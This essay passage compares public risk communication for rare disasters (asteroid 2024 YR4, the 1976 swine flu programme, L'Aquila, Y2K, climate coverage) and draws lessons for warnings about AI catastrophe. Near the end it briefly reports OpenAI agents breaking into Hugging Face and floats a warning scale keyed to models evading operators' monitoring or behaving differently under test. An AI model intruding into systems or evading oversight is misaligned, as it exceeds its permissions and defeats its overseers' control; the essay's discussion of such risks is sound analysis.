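Journalists may fear that readers will stop trusting a figure if they learn how uncertain it is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports tests of this with 5,780 people in five experiments, one of which ran in a live story on the BBC's website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty.

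People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from vague wording, such as saying that the true number could be higher or lower. A numerical range lowered trust little, if at all, so writers who have one should usually include it.

These findings may not carry over fully to AI, because the uncertainty about extinction comes mostly from disagreement among experts, not from sample size. In a 2020 review of research on scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reports of expert disagreement were more likely than numerical ranges to lower trust or belief. Hiding the disagreement would still be a mistake, since readers who discovered it later would have good reason to feel deceived.

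Audiences may care more about a speaker's reputation than about the margin of error in an estimate. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If a chief executive warns of a 25% chance of disaster, many people will wonder about his motives before they think about the number.

### Frightening people into action

Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction fail partly because people avoid thoughts of their own death. They rely on terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested this for AI. But when Richard Klein and colleagues (2022) repeated one of the theory's classic experiments in 21 laboratories, they found little sign of the effect.

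The wider research on frightening messages is more favourable to their use. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants, many of them in studies of health campaigns. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, which means that about 61% of people who received a frightening message scored above the average of those who received a milder one or none. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

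Frightening messages worked about twice as well when they also told people that they could do something effective about the danger. They also worked better for things people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than for habits they have to keep up. A smoker can see a doctor and a woman can go to her breast screening, but it is much less obvious what a reader worried about an AI model in a company's data centre should do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, fears for his job and mentions *The Terminator*, but adds, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

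Campaigners can offer readers a petition, while reporters can at least tell them which bills their representatives are considering, when the votes will take place, and what each bill would require of AI companies. Nobody has yet tested whether adding these details to a warning about AI makes people more likely to act.

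## How the public was told about other rare disasters

A public warning can run for months, and afterwards everyone learns whether the disaster came. Experiments in which people read a warning and answer some questions don't reproduce these conditions. Investigators have closely studied several real cases, including one in which officials reassured people instead of warning them.

### An asteroid with a 3% chance of impact

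A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and astronomers soon calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gives its width as 40 to 90 metres, large enough to severely damage a local area but not to threaten humanity.

The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1% in late January 2025. On 18 February it reached 3.1% according to NASA and 2.8% according to ESA. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the chance fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after that, and 0.004% within a week.

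The estimated chance of an impact changed because astronomers made new observations, not because they corrected a mistake, as someone following the news might have thought. Astronomers can't know exactly where an asteroid will be in eight years, so they calculate a range of possible positions. Suppose the range is a line a million kilometres long, and the Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, is somewhere on it. If every point on the line is equally likely, the chance of an impact is about 1.3%. New observations then shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%, although the asteroid is on the same course as before.

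When the line shrinks again, to 100,000 kilometres, the Earth has roughly a one in four chance of still being on it. If it is, the chance of an impact rises to about 13%. Otherwise it drops to zero. So the probability often rises before it falls to zero. Richard Moissl, who heads ESA's planetary defence office, told CBS News that it goes up "even though nothing has truly changed".

This doesn't mean the 3% was an exaggeration. A one-in-four chance of the probability rising to 13% and a three-in-four chance of it falling to zero average out to about 3.2%, which is where it stood before. Out of a hundred asteroids that each had a 3% chance of hitting the Earth, about three would hit, so a commentator who dismissed them all on the grounds that the odds always fall to zero would be disastrously wrong about three times.

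On 29 January, when the chance of impact was 1.2%, ESA (2025) had already told the public that an impact probability often rises at first and then drops quickly to zero. When the probability later did this, anyone who had read the explanation could see that the astronomers had expected it.

NASA was less consistent in how it described nearly the same danger. It called an impact "still an extremely low possibility" when the probability was 2.3%, or about one in 43, and later that month announced the highest impact probability it had ever recorded for an object of that size.

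The observations that settled whether the asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032 came from some of the world's largest telescopes in the second half of February, after a full moon had interrupted the work for about a week. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how an international network coordinated the observers so that they could check each other's work without duplicating it. For another year, there was still a chance of about 4% that the asteroid would hit the Moon. Then de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues used a space telescope to find it again, and ruled out a lunar impact as well as any impact on the Earth in the next hundred years (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026).

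### The Torino scale

Astronomers also had a standard way to describe the danger, the Torino scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999. It rates a possible impact from 0 to 10 by its likelihood and the damage it would do, with a fixed description for each level. The table summarizes six of these descriptions from NASA's published version.

| Level | Chance of a collision | Damage | Should the public pay attention? |
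|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | effectively zero | none expected | no |
| 1 | extremely unlikely | not specified | no |
| 3 | 1% or more | local destruction | yes, if it is less than ten years away |
| 4 | 1% or more | regional devastation | yes, if it is less than ten years away |
| 8 | certain | local destruction | not specified |
| 10 | certain | global climatic catastrophe | not specified |

When the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth passed 1%, its rating rose to level 3 on the Torino scale. At that level, the public and officials are advised to take notice, but are also told that new observations will most likely bring the rating back to zero. Once the chance fell below 1%, the asteroid dropped to level 1, and the official advice became "no cause for public attention or public concern". Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* reports that Richard Binzel, who invented the scale,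 thought these changes perfectly natural.

Before 2024 only two asteroids had been rated above 1, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), a search for older images of that asteroid. One was Apophis, which is much larger than 2024 YR4 and spent less than a week at level 4 in December 2004. The next year astronomers changed the description of levels 2 to 4 from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers", as Rayl (2005) reported, but kept the calculations behind the levels the same.

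The scale gives opposite advice for chances of 0.9% and 1.1%, which are practically the same. It also ignores how much time is left, although its wording partly makes up for that. Hirabayashi (2025), an aerospace engineer, thinks the bare probability gave the public little guidance in this case, and suggests astronomers could wait for more data before announcing a probability or develop new measures. Waiting would have spared people some worry, but NASA puts its risk list online, so journalists would have found the figure anyway, without the explanation.

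### A flu pandemic that never came

In February 1976 a 19-year-old soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories found that he had caught a swine flu virus similar to the one scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed millions. Sencer and Millar, who led the American government's response, write in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that more than 200 soldiers had probably been infected. The virus could evidently pass from person to person, but nobody knew whether it would spread beyond the base.

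In March 1976, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States". In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a review of the decision for the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) found that health officials had written of a "strong possibility" of a pandemic without estimating its probability. Privately, the experts' estimates ran from about 2% to 20%. A citizen who heard the word "possibility" alongside references to the 1918 flu pandemic could easily have assumed a much higher probability.

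More than 40 million Americans received the swine flu vaccine, but the pandemic never came. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* reports that more than 450 people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, as a result of the vaccine. The government halted the programme that December, and The New York Times called the affair a "fiasco".

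Preparing was not obviously wrong. The paralysis affected roughly one in 90,000 of those vaccinated. Suppose the vaccine would have saved 100,000 lives in a pandemic. Even if the chance of a pandemic was only 2%, the programme would have saved an expected 2,000 lives, far more than the few dozen people who died of the side effect. Officials could have told the public that a pandemic was unlikely, but could be so deadly that vaccination was worthwhile. Then the programme would not have looked like a blunder when no pandemic came.

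Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise officials for bundling several decisions into one. Manufacturers had to start making vaccine in the spring to have it ready by the autumn, but nobody had to inject it until the virus turned up again somewhere. One participant explained the reasoning at the time as a table with four boxes, for a pandemic or no pandemic and a programme or no programme. In this table, public health suffered only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. This leaves out what can go wrong when there is a programme and no pandemic, which was what happened.

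Supporters of immediate vaccination reasonably answered that influenza can spread across a country faster than nurses can vaccinate people. Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar still thought that when lives are at stake, it is better to do too much than too little. Whether stockpiling would have worked depends on how quickly the virus would have spread, which nobody found out.

The damage to trust outlasted the programme. Califano recalls in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's book that, less than two weeks after he took office, he had to decide whether to release influenza vaccine that the government had withheld because of the paralysis cases.

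### Reassurance before an earthquake

Small tremors had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when an official commission of scientists and engineers met there on 31 March 2009 to assess the danger. Most such series of tremors end without a large earthquake, but they make one more likely for a while, and L'Aquila lies in one of Italy's most dangerous earthquake zones.

Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, gave a television interview shortly before the meeting. He said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were steadily releasing energy, and he agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people and displaced 65,000, according to ANSA's *Earthquake scientists acquitted in L'Aquila ruling* (2014).

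The claim about energy was wrong. L'Aquila's earthquake had a magnitude of 6.3, so it released about 30,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 3.3 tremor. Even hundreds of small tremors could hardly have reduced the danger. According to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*, prosecutors argued that the reassurance had persuaded residents to sleep indoors that night. Relatives of the dead testified that their families used to go outside after a strong tremor.

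In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. The judge explained his reasons in a 943-page document. Physics World quotes his view that the defendants had taken part uncritically in a "media operation" that the head of civil protection had ordered to calm the public.

In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists, leaving De Bernardinis, the official who had made the reassuring statement, as the only one still convicted. The court reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's supreme court upheld the acquittals and the reduced sentence a year later (Cartlidge, 2015, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*).

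Many news reports described the scientists as on trial for failing to predict an earthquake. Mackinnon (2014) begins that way, then gives the actual charge, that they had negligently played down the risk. The difference matters because nobody can predict earthquakes, and if courts punished experts for failing to do so, experts would either keep quiet or constantly raise the alarm. Experts can much more easily avoid telling people they are safe without good evidence.

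After the L'Aquila earthquake, Italy convened an international commission of seismologists. It found that a burst of tremors can make a large earthquake a hundred or more times as likely as usual, even though the chance of one in the next few days is still below 1%. Officials could honestly have told people in L'Aquila that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than normal, and that those in old stone houses might want to sleep elsewhere after a strong tremor.

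### The year 2000 computer problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. A bank's program might then calculate that a loan from 1999 was minus 99 years old. During the 1990s, experts warned that this fault, known as Y2K, could disrupt electricity, telephones and payments.

The public heard two exaggerated versions of the Year 2000 computer problem. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that even reputable journalists paid too much attention to a handful of survivalists or played the problem down as a hoax meant to sell computer equipment. The committee thought talk of the death of civilisation was greatly exaggerated, but it took the fault seriously.

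Americans spent about $100 billion preparing for Y2K. When the date came, some Medicare payments arrived late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked poorly for a time, but there was no serious disruption. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that the effort was justified and the spending necessary. The committee was hardly neutral, since it had held 35 hearings to press for that effort. Slate noted in 2009 that the report avoided looking deeply into whether the money had been well spent.

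The quiet New Year is only weak evidence about whether the danger was real. The night would have been quiet if the warning was false, or if it was true and the repairs worked. Suppose someone had thought the danger was equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that if it was real, repairs had a 90% chance of preventing serious trouble. After the quiet night, they should lower their estimate of the probability that the danger was real only from 50% to about 47%.

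A country that made no repairs would provide a better test. If a real fault had an 80% chance of causing serious trouble there, a quiet night should lower the probability that the fault was real from 50% to 17%. Some countries started very late and spent much less than the United States, yet they also had little trouble, which the committee found "somewhat surprising". It suggested that these countries had fixed more in the last two months than outsiders realised and had learned from those that started earlier. They also kept extra staff on duty, and some turned their computers' clocks back. The United States also depended more on computers, so its risk was greater.

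Poor records also weaken the comparison. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre, although reliable news services had reported many there. Companies had no reason to publicise faults they could quietly fix. So the calm abroad suggests that Americans spent too much on at least some precautions, but it doesn't show that they could safely have done nothing.

The best evidence about the Y2K bug came from tests before the deadline, since engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see whether it failed. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts had expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. By the end of 1999, tests pointed to 0.001%, a rate at least 2,000 times lower. The warning about chips was badly wrong, and it was possible to know this before the new year. That does not discredit the warning about business software, where programmers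 had found and fixed a great many faults.

### False balance on climate change

Journalists usually try to be fair by giving both sides of a dispute about equal space. This creates a false balance when the evidence for the two sides is very unequal. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the best-known measurement of this problem, sampled 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002.

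Of these articles, 340 covered whether people were contributing to the warming. Just under 53% of those gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing and the view that natural changes could explain all the warming. Another 35% included both views but emphasised the human contribution, an approach Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the state of the science. About 6% mentioned only the human contribution, and another 6% emphasised doubts about it.

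News coverage of climate change got worse as the scientific evidence grew stronger. In 1988 and 1989, most articles emphasised the human contribution to warming. From 1990, when the United Nations' climate panel published its first assessment, articles commonly gave equal treatment to the opposing view. By then, a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople, some with industry support, had begun to appear regularly in the news.

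Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at 367 articles about how to respond to global warming, and counted 78% as balanced between urgent, compulsory measures and cautious, voluntary ones. They treated this as a second failure. Inkstain (2008), a blog, agrees that coverage of the science was falsely balanced but objects that they confused the science with the separate question of what people ought to do. The objection is a good one, because physicists can establish that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but how much people should pay to limit the warming also depends on what they value. News reports on that question can reasonably include several answers.

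The journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody recommended an alternative called weight-of-evidence reporting. Reporters should find out where most of the evidence and experts stand and tell the audience, but they don't have to decide for themselves who is right. A 2002 article might have said that nearly all climate scientists thought people were warming the planet and that a few disagreed, then briefly given the dissenters' reasons. The method can mislead when most experts are wrong, so reporters should still mention the minority view. It also depends on someone having assessed the evidence, as the climate panel does every few years.

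Newspapers have largely corrected the fault. In 2021, Maxwell Boykoff and colleagues examined coverage published in five countries since 2005 and reported that about 90% of it represented the science accurately.

### Whether AI is like climate change

Hashim argues in *The media reckons with AGI* that the press failed for decades to take the NASA scientist James Hansen seriously after he warned the Senate about climate change in 1988. He fears that journalists are making the same mistake with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, when they dismiss it as a marketing stunt. Hashim edits Transformer, a publication about AI, and works for the Tarbell Center.

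Hashim is right that calling something a stunt is no substitute for examining it. But his history doesn't fit Boykoff and Boykoff's figures, which show that newspapers mostly emphasised the human contribution in the first two years after Hansen spoke. They failed later, when the science was firmer, by giving a small minority half the space.

There is no such majority among AI researchers. Those surveyed by AI Impacts disagreed widely about the danger, so an article that gives space to both a worried researcher and a sceptical one is not falsely balanced in the way the climate articles were. A reporter can still show how many researchers hold each view by reporting the full distribution of answers and explaining that they are judgements, not measurements.

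False balance is possible on narrower questions about AI. OpenAI's own investigation confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a report that gave equal space to somebody who denied it would mislead readers. Whether later systems might disempower humanity is really disputed, and whether governments should slow AI down depends on people's values as well as the facts. Inkstain's distinction between what scientists know and what people should do is at least as useful for AI as for the climate.

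### Whether AI is like an asteroid

NASA and ESA separately used measurements of asteroid 2024 YR4's position to calculate the odds that it would hit Earth. They got nearly the same answer, and when the odds changed, they could identify the observations responsible. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have no comparable basis. If a researcher's estimate goes from 5% to 10%, the reason could be an experiment, a conversation or a change in mood.

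We also can't expect the probability of an AI catastrophe to change the way the asteroid's impact probability did. Each good observation narrows the range of an asteroid's possible positions, so the astronomers knew roughly when they would have an answer. More research on AI might narrow the disagreement, or it might reveal new dangers and new defences that leave people just as divided. A commentator who says that such scares always pass is assuming that AI will follow a pattern astronomers can explain for asteroids, but nobody has established that it will.

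For the same reason, a Torino scale for AI would have no agreed probability to use. It could instead be based on what people can observe. One level might apply when outside testers find that a model can evade its operators' monitoring in a test, and a higher one when a model does so in ordinary use. The scale could also list, for each level, who should respond and whether the public needs to do anything. OpenAI's "Critical" category is a step in this direction, but OpenAI controls the category and applies it to its own products.

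### When the people who warn also build the danger

Scientists who warn about asteroids and earthquakes don't cause them, but many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who build it or used to. AI companies may gain from sounding powerful, but also from convincing customers and governments that their products are safe. A company may therefore have reasons to exaggerate the danger on one occasion and play it down on another.

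Y2K is the closest of the five cases to AI. The computer industry had created the fault and earned a lot of money repairing it, which is partly why some people suspected a hoax. But any bank could test its own programs or pay someone else to, while outsiders have much less access to frontier models. The independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days in OpenAI's offices, whereas any astronomer can download the measurements of a threatening asteroid and check the odds of impact.

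AI companies also differ from astronomers in that they can reduce the danger by changing their own plans. If the head of an AI company warns of a catastrophe, a journalist should ask why the company doesn't stop, a question that makes little sense to ask NASA when it warns of an asteroid.

### Lessons that carry over to AI

The lesson of L'Aquila, that a reassurance needs as much evidence as a warning, applies to AI almost unchanged because it doesn't depend on having an accurate probability. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that present systems are not capable of causing a loss of control. An official who turned that into "AI is under control" would repeat De Bernardinis's mistake, since the judgement doesn't cover the systems that companies are building now. An unfounded reassurance is even more dangerous when it comes from the agency or company that most wants people to stay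 calm.

The swine flu programme is a reason to separate preparations from measures that are hard to reverse. For example, a government could require data centres to have a tested way of shutting down quickly, without ordering any of them to shut. It could also announce beforehand what evidence would lead it to go further. This works less well for AI than it might have for influenza, because doctors knew how to recognise the virus if it came back, while warning signs of an AI catastrophe might come too late or not at all.

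If governments impose strict safety rules on AI and no catastrophe follows, people will argue about whether the rules were necessary, as they did about Y2K. Tests like setting the clock forward could help settle the argument. OpenAI ran one when it repeated the Hugging Face test with its usual safeguards, and the models became much less likely to break into computers. Such a comparison can show what a precaution prevents before any disaster happens, as long as the models behave in the test as they would outside it.

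Good records of AI near misses would also help, and a law could encourage companies to report them. In 1998 Congress limited the legal liability of companies that shared information about Y2K in good faith, because many companies feared that admitting a fault would lead to lawsuits. A similar law for AI would have to protect only the report and not the conduct behind it, or a company could escape responsibility for a break-in by reporting it.
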